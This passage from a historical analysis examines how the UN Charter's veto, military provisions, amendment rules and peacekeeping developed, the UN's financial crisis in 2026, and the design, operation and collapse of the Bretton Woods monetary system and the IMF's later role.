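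The 23 questions also covered who would decide whether a matter was "procedural" and therefore exempt from the veto. The sponsors replied that the Charter usually made this clear, but that in doubtful cases the decision would itself be subject to the veto. A permanent member could thus veto the claim that a proposal was procedural and then veto the proposal itself, which became known as the double veto. This was not in the text of Article 27, and the smaller states' question had prompted the great powers to put a broad interpretation in writing.

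The boundary between procedural and other decisions stayed unclear in practice. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official study of the Council's early votes, classes a decision as procedural if it passed despite a permanent member's vote against it. By this test, decisions about the Council's agenda and the adjournment of its meetings were procedural, and nobody disputed that. Members disagreed about whether invitations to outsiders, fact-finding bodies and the admission of new states were procedural too. In July 1946, for example, the Soviet delegate voted against letting Canada join a discussion of atomic energy and claimed that the question was not procedural, but the Council's president invited Canada anyway.

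Herbert Evatt, the Australian delegate, led the opposition to a broad veto. He accepted that the great powers should have a veto over military action, because they would have to do the fighting, but he objected to "a veto on a talking match". One of his proposals would have required three permanent members to block a decision. Senator Tom Connally, a Democrat in the American delegation, responded to the critics by tearing up a copy of the draft Charter and telling them that defeating the veto would do the same. The committee eventually approved the voting rule by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba opposed and fifteen states abstaining.

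Stalin's concession had at least protected the Council's right to discuss a dispute. The smaller states were also promised a chance to reopen the Charter. As signed in 1945, Article 109 let two-thirds of the General Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council (nine since 1968) call a conference to review it. (Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that either body can do this alone, but the Charter requires both.) If no conference had met within ten years, the proposal to hold one would go on the Assembly's agenda automatically. No single great power could prevent such a conference. But the promise was much less useful to opponents of the veto than it might have seemed, because any change the conference recommended would need ratification by all five permanent members, and each could therefore block a proposal to weaken its veto.

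They had more success on other subjects. In *1945's Lesson* (2015), Plesch and Weiss credit Latin American governments with the emphasis on regional arrangements, and recently decolonized states and other supporters of self-determination with influencing the chapters on colonies and trusteeship. Women from South America led the effort to write equality into the text. Plesch and Weiss's longer article, *1945's Forgotten Insight* (2015), names the Brazilian feminist Berta Lutz in particular. Van der Merwe and Hadshar are right that Britain and the United States did most of the preparatory drafting, but others also shaped the result. The Soviet Union, for example, drafted little of the Charter but had a decisive influence on the voting rule.

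### Winning American consent

The Charter needed a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, where the League had failed, so Roosevelt involved Republicans early. In the autumn of 1943 both houses of Congress passed resolutions in favour of some kind of international body to keep the peace. Three of the seven American delegates at San Francisco were Republicans, including Senator Arthur Vandenberg, whose support mattered a great deal. Woodrow Wilson had taken less influential Republicans to Paris in 1919.

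The veto made these politicians' job easier. Vandenberg was pleased by how "conservative" it was "from a nationalist standpoint", and Truman later wrote that nothing would have passed the Senate without it. James cites such remarks to correct the popular story that Stalin forced the veto on reluctant Americans.

Governments also tried to shape public opinion. Scott-Smith notes in *A Transition of Internationalisms* that the first agency to carry the United Nations name, in 1942, was an information office. In late 1944 the State Department began its first major publicity campaign. It sent an eight-page pamphlet with the text of the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people. The Woodrow Wilson Foundation mailed another 318,000 copies and nearly went bankrupt. The Union for Democratic Action released a million copies of a cartoon brochure, *From the Garden of Eden to Dumbarton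 Oaks*.

Polls moved in the direction the campaigners wanted. The share of Americans who had heard of Dumbarton Oaks rose from 43 per cent in December 1944 to 60 per cent by March 1945. Support for the San Francisco conference rose from 60 per cent after Roosevelt's State of the Union address in January to 80 per cent after Yalta. On 28 July the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

It is hard to say how much of this the pamphlets caused, because there was no comparison group and the rise in support after Yalta may have been a response to the news. Congress had endorsed the general idea a year before the main campaign started. The campaign probably made it harder for individual senators to oppose the Charter, and Connally cited polls and supportive organizations in the ratification debate. But the evidence doesn't show that the vote would have failed without the campaign.

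Van der Merwe and Hadshar also give outside intellectuals and campaigning groups a large role. They write that a report by the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, founded by the historian James Shotwell, "formed the basis" of the American proposals at Dumbarton Oaks. This is probably too strong, because by their own account the State Department had been producing drafts since March 1943. Outsiders did contribute ideas, and some advised officials directly. But the State Department chose which groups to invite to San Francisco, and left out both isolationists and supporters of world government. The influence of the groups that did attend is therefore weak evidence that outside pressure can change a government's mind.

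Van der Merwe and Hadshar also count the journalist Walter Lippmann among the moderate thinkers whom officials brought into the planning. But in a passage quoted in Grove Atlantic's *United Nations*, Lippmann publicly warned against relying on a world organization to establish peace, because he thought the victorious governments were responsible for order.

### Which features could have been different

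A veto for the strongest powers was close to inevitable. Moscow insisted on one, the US Senate would probably have refused to join without one, and the British had written one into their instructions before the talks began. James concludes that there could have been no UN without at least three vetoes, although the article's title calls them "evitable". The main evidence that the veto could have been avoided is an American option from December 1943 under which three of the four powers could outvote the fourth. It shows that officials had thought of an alternative, but James finds doubts about the veto only among staff, while the political leaders supported it.

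The number of vetoes was more open. Roosevelt wanted China to have a permanent seat and for a while considered Brazil too, while Stalin would have preferred only two permanent members. France's seat is the one that could most clearly have gone differently. Van der Merwe and Hadshar credit it largely to Churchill, but the British documents point at least as much to the Foreign Office. Jebb and Webster drafted the instruction to propose France, and the great powers agreed to the proposal at Dumbarton Oaks. Before the San Francisco conference, the French government indicated that it would not take the seat, because it hoped to lead the smaller states. The American secretary of state, Edward Stettinius, worked to change its mind, and French officials came to see that a veto could stop the Council from interfering in their affairs, including their colonies. According to Schlesinger, whom James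 quotes, the campaign against the veto gradually collapsed after France switched sides.

A French refusal in 1945 was therefore a real possibility, though it is less clear that the refusal would have lasted. Britain wanted another European power on the Council, and France had colonial interests to protect, so France might well have asked for the seat within a few years. The French government may also have been bargaining all along. In MacAskill's terms, France's seat looks highly contingent in 1945 but perhaps only moderately contingent over eighty years.

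The veto could also have been broader or narrower. Three of the four powers wanted members to abstain from voting on their own disputes, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto even over discussion. The final rule came from a compromise at Yalta and one conversation in Moscow, either of which could have gone differently. Van der Merwe and Hadshar suggest that the important choices came later, when the United States and the Soviet Union began using the veto on matters other than war and peace. But the sponsors had already claimed the double veto in June 1945, and the United States did not cast its first veto until 1970.

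It is unclear how much a narrower veto would have mattered, since no rule would have made it safe to use force against the United States or the Soviet Union. A duty to abstain would have mattered more for Britain and France, on which the Council might realistically have imposed sanctions.

The human rights clauses are harder to classify. Campaigning groups secured the provision for a human rights commission, and there are fairly good grounds for calling this contingent, since the groups won so little else. The Charter would probably have mentioned human rights anyway, because the Declaration by United Nations had named them among the Allies' aims in 1942 and the Dumbarton Oaks proposals referred to them once.

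All these judgements depend on guesses about what people would have done in situations that never arose. James and the Forethought note both rely heavily on Schlesinger, so their agreement is often not independent confirmation. The participants' own statements also need care, since Connally, for example, had every reason to exaggerate when he told the smaller states that they could have the veto or no Charter at all. Private documents from the time, such as the record of Roosevelt's worry about Mexico or a French diplomat's cable on the uses of a veto, are better evidence. American officials were in a good position to judge what other governments would accept, because they were secretly reading those governments' diplomatic cables.

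The hardest thing to judge is what would have followed a breakdown at San Francisco. Stettinius believed that if Stalin had supported Molotov on 6 June, the conference would have produced no United Nations. He may have been right about the conference, but governments could have tried again. They would then have been negotiating after Hiroshima, with the war over and relations with Moscow worsening. The American planners had called the conference during the war because they feared countries would lose interest in world affairs once peace came. That might have happened, or the atomic bomb might have made governments more willing to accept a strong organization.

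## Which provisions of the Charter worked, changed or lapsed

The Charter's articles had the same authors and took effect on the same day, but some still operate as written while governments stopped obeying others. Peacekeeping, the UN's best-known activity, has no article of its own. Many explanations of why an institution lasts, such as the Allied victory, American power and the difficulty of amending the text, apply to the whole treaty, so they cannot by themselves explain why one article worked and another failed.

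### Standing forces

The League had no troops of its own, and Article 43 was meant to keep the UN from having the same weakness. Every member promised to make forces, bases and rights of passage available to the Security Council, on terms to be settled in later agreements. The Military Staff Committee that Jebb had proposed, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, would direct these forces. A state outside the Council that supplied troops could take part in decisions about using them.

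No Article 43 agreement to supply the Security Council with armed forces exists. Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, describes how the attempt to reach one failed. In February 1946 the Council asked the Military Staff Committee to draft a framework, and in April 1947 the Committee reported agreement on 25 of 41 articles. The Soviet Union wanted the permanent members' contributions to be equal in size and composition, because it feared that unequal ones would favour its Western rivals. The other four wanted "comparable" contributions, so that a country with a strong navy could send mainly ships. They also disagreed about stationing the forces at overseas bases. According to the United Nations' record, the Council provisionally adopted the agreed articles that summer, but it could not agree on what the permanent members should contribute and never discussed the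 other disputed articles.

The Cold War, the usual explanation for the lack of Article 43 agreements, may well have stopped the talks in 1947, but events in the 1990s suggest that something else kept them from restarting. Russia became the keenest of the permanent members on Article 43, and Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali included the agreements in his proposals. But the United States and Britain did not publicly support the idea, and during the Gulf War the United States had opposed putting allied forces under the Military Staff Committee. This fits another explanation, which Levin attributes to the historian Jonathan Soffer, that governments did not want to surrender control of their own armies.

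The Committee's rules require it to meet at least every two weeks, and it held 33 meetings in 2023. In 2012 the permanent members asked its advice on an African Union force in Somalia, and the Council seems to have used some of that advice. But the Committee has never commanded any troops. By Gray's test it is close to a zombie, though it has recently been somewhat active as an advisory body.

When the Council has wanted a war fought, in Korea, Kuwait and Libya, it has authorized volunteers to fight it under their own commanders.

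### The veto and the duty to abstain

The veto could be used without further agreement. As of 7 April 2026, *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) lists 156 vetoes by the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 by the United States, 30 by Britain, 22 by China and 18 by France. Two more were cast in private meetings whose records do not identify who cast them. Together, these vetoes blocked 265 proposals.

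Which permanent members used the veto most depended on who had a majority in the Security Council. As Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts, most members leaned towards the West between 1946 and 1965, and in those years the Soviet Union used the veto often while the United States never did. Many of the early Soviet vetoes kept new states out of the UN. Decolonization then changed the membership, and from 1966 to 1989 the United States vetoed far more resolutions than the Soviet Union did. The United States has most often used its veto to protect Israel. Britain and France last cast a veto in December 1989.

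The veto blocked much of the Council's work. During the Cold War the Council imposed sanctions on only two countries, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. In the 1990s, however, vetoes stopped just ten draft resolutions. The permanent members cast 36 vetoes in the 25 years to 2014 and 47 in the following ten. The veto rule stayed the same throughout, so the variation must come mainly from relations between the powers. These counts leave out proposals that nobody put to a vote because a veto was certain.

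The other half of the Yalta compromise, the duty of Council members to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of their own disputes, has almost disappeared. Security Council Report counts eight times that India, Britain or Egypt complied between 1946 and 1951, and cites a scholar who found sixteen times that members failed to comply between 1952 and 1990. Argentina invoked the rule in June 1960, when the Council voted on Israel's removal of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory, but such cases have been extremely rare since.

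A permanent member can use the veto simply by voting no, but the duty to abstain depends on the restraint of the state it binds. That state can deny that it is a party or that the matter is a "dispute" at all. The duty to abstain, which the smaller states kept at Yalta, therefore turned out to be much less useful to them than the veto was to the great powers.

### Uniting for Peace and the force of 1956

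Article 27 requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. Read literally, this would let any of them block a decision by abstaining or staying away, but from 1946 the Council did not count an abstention as a veto. In June 1950 the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council because the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held China's seat. His absence allowed the Council to recommend military help for South Korea, but after he returned in August it could do little more.

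The United States took the matter to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Uniting for Peace resolution, adopted on 3 November 1950, lets the Assembly consider a matter at once and recommend collective measures, including force, if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. The Council can refer a case by a procedural vote, which no member can veto, or the Assembly can take one up itself. But the Assembly cannot give orders, and it has used the procedure to recommend force only once, over Korea in 1951. By Security Council Report's count, the Council has made eight referrals and the Assembly has invoked the procedure five times.

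In 1956 the Security Council used the General Assembly to get around British and French vetoes. Egypt had nationalized the Suez Canal in July. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October by secret arrangement with Britain and France, which vetoed an American draft resolution telling Israel to withdraw and attacked Egypt themselves. On 31 October the Council sent the matter to the Assembly over British and French objections, and on 2 November the Assembly called for a ceasefire.

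Britain and France said they had intervened to separate the two armies. Lester Pearson, the Canadian foreign minister, proposed that the UN do this instead. On 4 November the Assembly gave Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld 48 hours to produce a plan, and the next day it set up a command. The first troops reached Egypt on 15 November. Hammarskjöld had to invent the rules as he went:

- The force needed Egypt's consent to be there.
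- None of the permanent members supplied troops.
- Soldiers could shoot only in self-defence.

About 6,000 soldiers from ten countries eventually served in the UN force. British and French troops had left by late December, and Israel withdrew from Sinai and Gaza by March 1957. American financial pressure on Britain probably did more to end the invasion than the force did, but the force gave the invaders a less humiliating way to leave. The force could stay only with Egypt's consent, which was also a weakness. Egypt told it to leave in May 1967, and war with Israel followed within weeks.

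Hammarskjöld placed peacekeeping in an imaginary "Chapter Six and a Half", between the Charter's chapters on peaceful settlement and enforcement. The Soviet Union and France refused to pay for some of the early operations. In 1962 the International Court of Justice advised that the costs were legitimate expenses of the organization. Under Article 19, a member two years in arrears loses its Assembly vote. The Assembly avoided almost all voting in its 1964–65 session so that it would not have to test this rule against the Soviet Union, and the United States then gave up trying to have it enforced. Small states have since lost their votes under Article 19, but no permanent member has.

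Peacekeeping partly replaced the forces that Article 43 was meant to provide. This suited the great powers, which could approve each mission separately and leave the soldiering to others. Levin notes that in July 2024 none of the seven largest suppliers of troops had a seat on the Security Council. Article 44 gives countries required to supply troops the right to take part in the Council's decisions about using them, but that right does not extend to countries that contribute voluntarily.

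### Amending the text

Article 108 requires two-thirds of all members, now 129 of 193, to vote for an amendment. Two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members. A permanent member that loses the vote can therefore still block the amendment by refusing to ratify it.

Governments have nevertheless enlarged the Security Council once. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to raise the number of elected members from six to ten, in response to the many new African and Asian states. Of the five permanent members, only China, represented by the Nationalist government, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the amendment by the end of August 1965. Refusing would have offended states that both Cold War blocs were courting, and no permanent member lost its veto or seat.

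Until 1965, a Security Council decision needed seven votes out of eleven, so the five permanent members, if they agreed, still had to win over two others. Since then it has needed nine out of fifteen, so they have to win over four. The elected members can now pass a resolution by themselves if every permanent member abstains, which was impossible when there were six of them.

Later proposals have mostly concerned new permanent seats, which are much harder to agree on. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan campaigned for permanent seats. Italy, Pakistan and others opposed any new permanent members, the African Union wanted seats with a veto, and China opposed a seat for Japan. Kahler's *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) says such reforms are slow because one country's gain in influence usually means another's loss. That was less true of the 1965 enlargement, because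 elected seats rotate and many countries could hope to hold one. The few other amendments have likewise changed only the size of a body or a voting threshold.

Article 109 automatically put a Charter review conference on the Assembly's agenda in 1955, as the smaller states had arranged. Approval had become easier by then, requiring only a simple majority in the Assembly and the votes of any seven Council members. A State Department position paper from that year supported a conference in principle but recommended setting no date and not holding it before 1957, because 1956 was an election year. The Assembly agreed to hold one at an "appropriate time", and the Council concurred by nine votes to one in UN Security Council resolution 110 (1955), but the conference has still not been held.

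Article 109 provides for a conference to review the Charter, but none has been held. Sharei, who campaigns for Charter review, calls the article an unfulfilled promise. No government needed to use a veto to stop the conference, and none did, because there was little reason to spend months negotiating changes that a single permanent member could then block.

### Changes that needed no amendment

The United Nations had 51 original members and now has 193. Each applicant needs the Security Council's recommendation, which is subject to the veto, so admissions almost stopped in the early 1950s. In 1948 the International Court had advised that a member may not make its vote for one applicant depend on the admission of others. Governments ended the deadlock in December 1955 through a deal much like the kind the Court had said was not allowed, and sixteen states were admitted on one day. The new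 members that decolonization brought in then changed the Assembly more than any amendment to the Charter did.

Article 23 still gives permanent seats to the "Republic of China" and the "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics", although the People's Republic of China and Russia now hold them. The Republic of China's government had controlled only Taiwan and some smaller islands since 1949, and on 25 October 1971 the Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognize the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative. The Assembly treated this as a question of who represented an existing member, so the Council had no part in the decision and the Republic of China had no chance to veto it. Russia took over the Soviet seat in December 1991 after President Boris Yeltsin sent a letter to the secretary-general and nobody objected.

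The Trusteeship Council supervised eleven territories, nearly all of them former League mandates, on their way to self-government or independence. The last, Palau, became independent in October 1994, and the Council suspended its work a month later. The Council finished its job for the territories it covered, but South Africa had refused to place South West Africa, now Namibia, under the system, and most colonies became independent outside it. World leaders agreed in 2005 to delete the Council's chapter from the Charter, but it is still there, as are the provisions for the forces that never existed.

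### Comparing the provisions

| Provision | What it needed after 1945 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Article 43 forces | Agreement among the permanent members, then treaties with contributors | Never put into effect |
| Veto | Nothing | Still in use |
| Duty to abstain | Restraint by states in a dispute | Widely ignored since the 1950s |
| Trusteeship | An agreement for each territory | Completed in 1994 |
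| Admission of members | A Council recommendation and an Assembly vote | 51 members became 193 |
| Review conference | Votes to call it, then ratification of any changes | Agreed in principle in 1955, never held |

Provisions generally worked when the states whose cooperation they needed had their own reasons to cooperate. Whether a provision applied automatically or left something to negotiate is a poorer guide to whether it survived. Trusteeship depended on later agreements, which governments did conclude. The duty to abstain lapsed even though it applied from the start. Realists would expect roughly this pattern, but they would have more trouble explaining the 1965 enlargement, which four of the five permanent members had declined to vote for.

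Comparing the provisions can rule out explanations that apply equally to every article, such as the drafters' skill or the timing of the conference. It is much weaker evidence for which of the remaining explanations is right, because there are only a few provisions to compare, they dealt with problems of very different difficulty, and they affected one another. For example, peacekeeping might never have developed if Article 43 had worked. The comparison also can't show whether the UN would have survived without the veto, because all the other provisions operated with the veto in place.

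### The UN in 2026

Money is now the UN's most urgent problem. It ended 2025 with a record $1.6 billion in unpaid dues, and arrears across the regular budget, peacekeeping and two tribunals exceed $6.5 billion, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). The 2026 regular budget is $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent below the previous year's. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the latest peacekeeping budget at $5.1 billion, 10 per cent less than the one before. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) reports that in October Secretary-General António Guterres put the number of regular-budget posts cut at 3,116 and proposed a further 1.2 per cent reduction for 2027.

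An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. The UN had to return unspent money to its members as credits, even when the money was unspent only because members had not paid it. If members owed 100 and paid 80, and the UN spent the 80, the rule treated the missing 20 as savings and took 20 off the next year's bills. On 30 June 2026 the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns only money it has. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that without the change the UN would have had to return $420 million in January 2027, about 13 per cent of its 2026 regular budget (Xinhua, *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix*, 2026). He also warned that cash for the regular budget would run out after August unless more dues arrived, and expected the United States to owe about $1.8 billion by the end of the year if it paid nothing more.

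The United States has also been leaving international bodies. In early 2025 President Donald Trump ordered withdrawal from the World Health Organization and ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council. On 7 January 2026 he ordered the government out of 66 more bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). Several deal with climate change, including the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Many UN entities have no separate membership to give up. For these, withdrawal means ending participation or funding, according to IBFD's *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities*. In September the United States gave notice that it would leave the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia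 and Belarus had left before, according to Lee (2026), *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*.

The order did not take the United States out of the UN or the Security Council, and Washington still tries to use the Council. On 17 September it proposed extending the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions reimposed on Iran in 2025. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal. The experts' mandate was not renewed, although the sanctions remain legally in force (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*). In April, Russia and China had also vetoed a resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

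These events support the view that the UN is hollowing out, keeping its legal form while members withhold the money and cooperation it needs. Other changes suggest that it is adapting again. The Assembly has changed a roughly 75-year-old financial rule. Since 2022 it has also had to meet within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. It debated the Iran vote on 1 October under this rule, and China defended its position there, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Kahler sees both "heightened uncertainty and persistent resilience", and points out that deadlock and major powers' disregard for the rules long predate the present crisis.

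The UN has survived large arrears before. The Soviet Union and France withheld money in the 1960s, and the United States ran up more than a billion dollars of debt in the 1990s before Congress agreed in 1999 to pay most of it. But the United States supported the earlier improvisations. It promoted Uniting for Peace, and in 1956 it pressed its own allies to withdraw from Egypt and helped fly in the UN's troops. It is now the largest debtor, and the new accounting rule cannot make it pay. The adaptations of the 1950s gave the UN new things to do, while the recent ones have mostly helped it cope with lost money and blocked decisions, so for now the evidence for hollowing out is stronger.

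## Money and trade: the Bretton Woods bodies, the failed trade organization and GATT

Governments have changed the economic part of the settlement a great deal, while hardly touching the text of the UN Charter. The fixed exchange rates that were the central rule of the 1944 Bretton Woods agreement collapsed within thirty years, but the IMF, which oversaw them, still exists. On trade, governments spent years designing an International Trade Organization that never opened, then relied for 47 years on GATT, the stopgap agreement they had signed while waiting for it.

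### The British and American plans

A country that buys more abroad than it sells runs down its reserves of gold and foreign currency. Eventually it has to import less, borrow, or devalue its currency so that its exports become cheaper. A country with a surplus is not forced to adjust in this way. In the 1930s many governments had devalued or blocked imports, which passed the problem on to their neighbours. British and American officials both wanted to prevent a repeat, but they disagreed about how much of the adjustment surplus countries should make.

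The British plan, the economist John Maynard Keynes's *Proposals for an International Clearing Union* (1942), described a bank for central banks that would keep accounts in a new unit, bancor. A country with a trade surplus would build up a credit, and one with a deficit could run an overdraft up to a quota based on its prewar trade. Every debit would be another member's credit, so the Union could never run out of money.

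Members would pay charges on both debts and credits. The charge would be 1 per cent a year on the part of a member's average balance above a quarter of its quota, plus another 1 per cent on the part above half. A member with a quota of 100 and an average balance of 60 would pay 1 per cent of 35 plus 1 per cent of 10, or 0.45 a year.

The plan was still harder on debtors. Once a country's debt passed half its quota, the Union's board could require it to devalue, control outflows of capital and hand over some gold. A creditor whose balance passed half its quota only had to discuss remedies with the board, and kept the final decision. Keynes also said the charges were not essential to the scheme.

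Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury proposed a fund instead. Members would contribute gold and their own currencies, and those in difficulty could draw on the pool. Time magazine reported in 1943 that White's fund would hold $5 billion and that the United States would keep an effective veto over its decisions.

The main difference for Washington was how much it might have to lend. Suppose five members of Keynes's Union have quotas of 100 each and four of them use their overdrafts in full. The fifth then holds 400 in bancor, four times its own quota, as payment for goods it has already shipped. Everyone expected the United States to be that fifth member. Under White's plan, it could lose no more than it had paid in, which the final agreement set at $2.75 billion.

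White's plan won largely because the United States had the money. By the end of the war it held about two-thirds of the world's monetary gold, and Britain needed American loans. Boughton (2002), in *Why White, Not Keynes?*, thinks this is only part of the explanation, because White was also more multilateral than Keynes and cared more about monetary discipline. Keynes's own paper supports the point about multilateralism, since it proposed that the United States and Britain write the rules by themselves and invite others later, to avoid "the delays and confused counsels of an international conference". White wanted the main creditors to control the money, but according to the IMF's *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (2024), he also insisted that the many small members have at least 10 per cent of the votes.

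Keynes saw the war as a temporary opportunity. He doubted that anyone would ever work out a comprehensive scheme except through "a single act of creation made possible by the unity of purpose" that victory would bring.

### How par values worked

Under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944), each member declared a par value for its currency in gold or US dollars. The United States agreed to buy and sell gold at $35 an ounce. Other governments had to keep market rates within 1 per cent of par. From 1949, for example, the pound's par value was $2.80, so its price could move between about $2.77 and $2.83. If it fell to the bottom of that range, the Bank of England had to buy pounds with its dollar reserves.

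A member with a quota of 100 normally paid 25 in gold and 75 in its own currency. It could then use its own currency to buy others from the Fund, up to 25 a year, until the Fund held 200 of its currency. That allowed it to draw 125 in all, over at least five years. Charges rose with the size and age of the debt, but surplus countries paid nothing. One clause, aimed at surplus countries, let other members restrict payments in any currency the Fund declared scarce. The Fund never declared one scarce, even when most of Europe was short of dollars in the late 1940s.

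A government could propose a new par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the Articles did not define. The Fund had to accept any change that, together with all earlier ones, came to no more than 10 per cent of the initial par value. It could object to larger changes, but not because of the member's domestic social or political policies. The Articles required members to consult the Fund even on changes within the 10 per cent limit, though Meltzer (1991), in *U.S. Policy in the Bretton Woods Era*, writes that these needed no consultation.

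The design also depended on letting governments control flows of capital. Economists now describe the problem as a trilemma, in which a country can have only two of three things at once: a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own interest-rate policy. If a government cuts interest rates to reduce unemployment, investors move their money abroad and the currency falls. The 1944 rules let governments stop the money from leaving, so they could fix the exchange rate and still fight unemployment.

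Bordo (2017), in *The Operation and Demise of the Bretton Woods System; 1958 to 1971*, describes how quickly large members broke the rules. France set up multiple exchange rates in 1948. The Fund barred France from borrowing until 1952, which did little harm because France was receiving Marshall Plan aid. Britain gave the Fund 24 hours' notice before devaluing by 30 per cent in September 1949, and 23 other countries soon devalued too. Canada let its dollar float for more than a decade from 1950. The Fund warned against this, but the Canadian economy did better than it had under par values.

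The Fund had little influence in these years because it was too small to pay for reconstruction. The Marshall Plan provided about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, more than the Fund's entire resources. European currencies became convertible for ordinary trade only in December 1958, so the system ran as designed for less than thirteen years.

### Triffin's dilemma

In 1960 the economist Robert Triffin pointed out a flaw in the Bretton Woods system. World trade was growing faster than the supply of gold, so other countries held dollars as reserves. To supply those dollars, the United States had to pay out more abroad than it took in, which added to the claims that foreign governments could present for American gold. The world would run short of reserves if the United States stopped, but if it continued, the claims would outgrow the gold and holders would have a reason to convert their dollars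 before others did, as in a run on a bank.

The dollar's gold backing shrank as Triffin had feared. According to Meltzer, the United States had $19.5 billion in gold at the end of 1959, and Bordo finds that total foreign claims in dollars were then about as large. By 1964 the claims of foreign governments and central banks alone exceeded the gold stock. By August 1971 the United States held roughly $10 billion in gold against about $40 billion of these official claims.

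American officials tried to delay a run on US gold. From 1961 eight central banks pooled gold to hold the London market price near $35 an ounce. The Federal Reserve arranged to swap currencies with other central banks so that they would not ask for gold, and expanded these credit lines from $900 million in 1962 to $11.2 billion in 1971. Washington also pressured West Germany by threatening to withdraw American troops. In 1969 IMF members created special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the Fund could issue itself. SDRs were close to Keynes's bancor, but they came too late and in too small a quantity to help.

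Triffin expected the United States to protect its gold by raising interest rates, which would have caused a depression. Instead, from 1965 the Federal Reserve let inflation rise while the government spent heavily on the Vietnam War and new social programmes. Trade then spread the inflation to countries with surpluses, mainly West Germany. Meltzer notes that the system's designers in 1944 had no rule against this, because they were guarding against another depression and gave little or no thought to American inflation.

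Adjustable rates also encouraged speculation. Governments put off devaluing because it looked like failure, and by the time they had to act, everyone could see it coming. A speculator who sold a pound at $2.80 before the devaluation of November 1967 could buy it back afterwards at $2.40. If Britain had held out, the speculator would have lost very little. As capital controls became less effective, speculative attacks grew larger.

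Surplus countries also resisted raising the value of their currencies, since this would hurt their exporters. West Germany revalued by only 5 per cent in 1961 and did not do so again until 1969. By then American officials wanted surplus countries to adjust, as the British had in 1942. Keynes's charges would have fallen on West Germany, but they probably would not have changed its policy, because 1 or 2 per cent a year on part of its balance was a small price for keeping exporters happy.

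In early August 1971, France and Britain signalled that they intended to convert dollars into gold. On 15 August, President Richard Nixon ended convertibility. Governments agreed on new fixed rates that December, but by March 1973 the major currencies were floating.

The collapse of Bretton Woods could probably have been delayed for longer than Triffin thought. In 1966 three economists, Emile Despres, Charles Kindleberger and Walter Salant, argued that foreigners held dollars because they found them useful, and that the United States was acting as the world's bank. Foreigners have gone on holding dollars for half a century without gold behind them, which supports this argument. The promise to exchange dollars for gold at $35 an ounce made a run possible, but American inflation strongly influenced when it came.

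The Articles still banned floating, so for five years most of the largest members were in breach of the treaty. Amended Articles took effect on 1 April 1978, the date the U.S. Code gives for the American law accepting them. Under the current *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, each member chooses its own exchange arrangement and notifies the Fund, which exercises "firm surveillance" over exchange-rate policies. A schedule at the back still contains rules for how par values would work, including the phrase "fundamental disequilibrium", but no member has a par value.

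### A new job for the Fund

The Fund stayed open after its first task ended. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* describes how it turned from exchange rates to lending in debt, currency and banking crises, and to monitoring the world economy.

The change was smaller than it sounds, because the Fund had been lending to countries short of foreign currency all along, including Britain in 1957, 1961 and 1964. The first article of its constitution also gave it broad purposes, such as helping members through payment difficulties without "measures destructive of national or international prosperity". Par values were only one means of pursuing those purposes, so the Fund could carry on without them, although its borrowers and their reasons for borrowing changed.

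In August 1982 Mexico told the United States that it could no longer service its debts to foreign banks. The banks as a group stood to lose less if they lent Mexico enough to keep paying, but each bank wanted the others to provide the money. The Fund's managing director, Jacques de Larosière, refused to approve the Fund's own loan until the banks had pledged about $5 billion in new credit. Few other bodies could have done this. The Fund had its own money, could ask Mexico to change its policies, and did not compete with the banks. It played a similar role in other Latin American countries, then in Asia in 1997–98 and in Europe after 2008.

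Organizational sociologists would explain the Fund's new role by its large expert staff, which was looking for work. But the staff could not have lent to Mexico without the consent of creditor governments, which held most of the votes and had banks to protect. Keohane's theory fits at least as well, because the Fund already had subscriptions, procedures and a nearly worldwide membership, so using it for a new problem was much easier than founding another institution. Its membership grew from 40 countries in 1946 to 191 today. By most measures the Fund is a vital institution, though many borrowers dislike the conditions on its loans.

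The World Bank went through a similar change. The text reproduced in the *Bretton Woods Agreement Act* sets its authorized capital at $10 billion and limits membership to members of the Fund. The Bank made its first loan in 1947, for reconstruction in France, but the Marshall Plan soon took over that work in Europe and the Bank turned to development lending.

### The arithmetic of 85 per cent

At first, each member of the Fund had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota. Under the quotas agreed in 1944, the United States had 27,750 of 99,000 votes, or 28 per cent. Changing quotas required four-fifths of the votes, so any country with more than 20 per cent could block a change. As the American share fell towards 20 per cent, amendments in 1969 and 1978 raised the threshold to 85 per cent, so that just over 15 per cent of the votes was enough to block a change.

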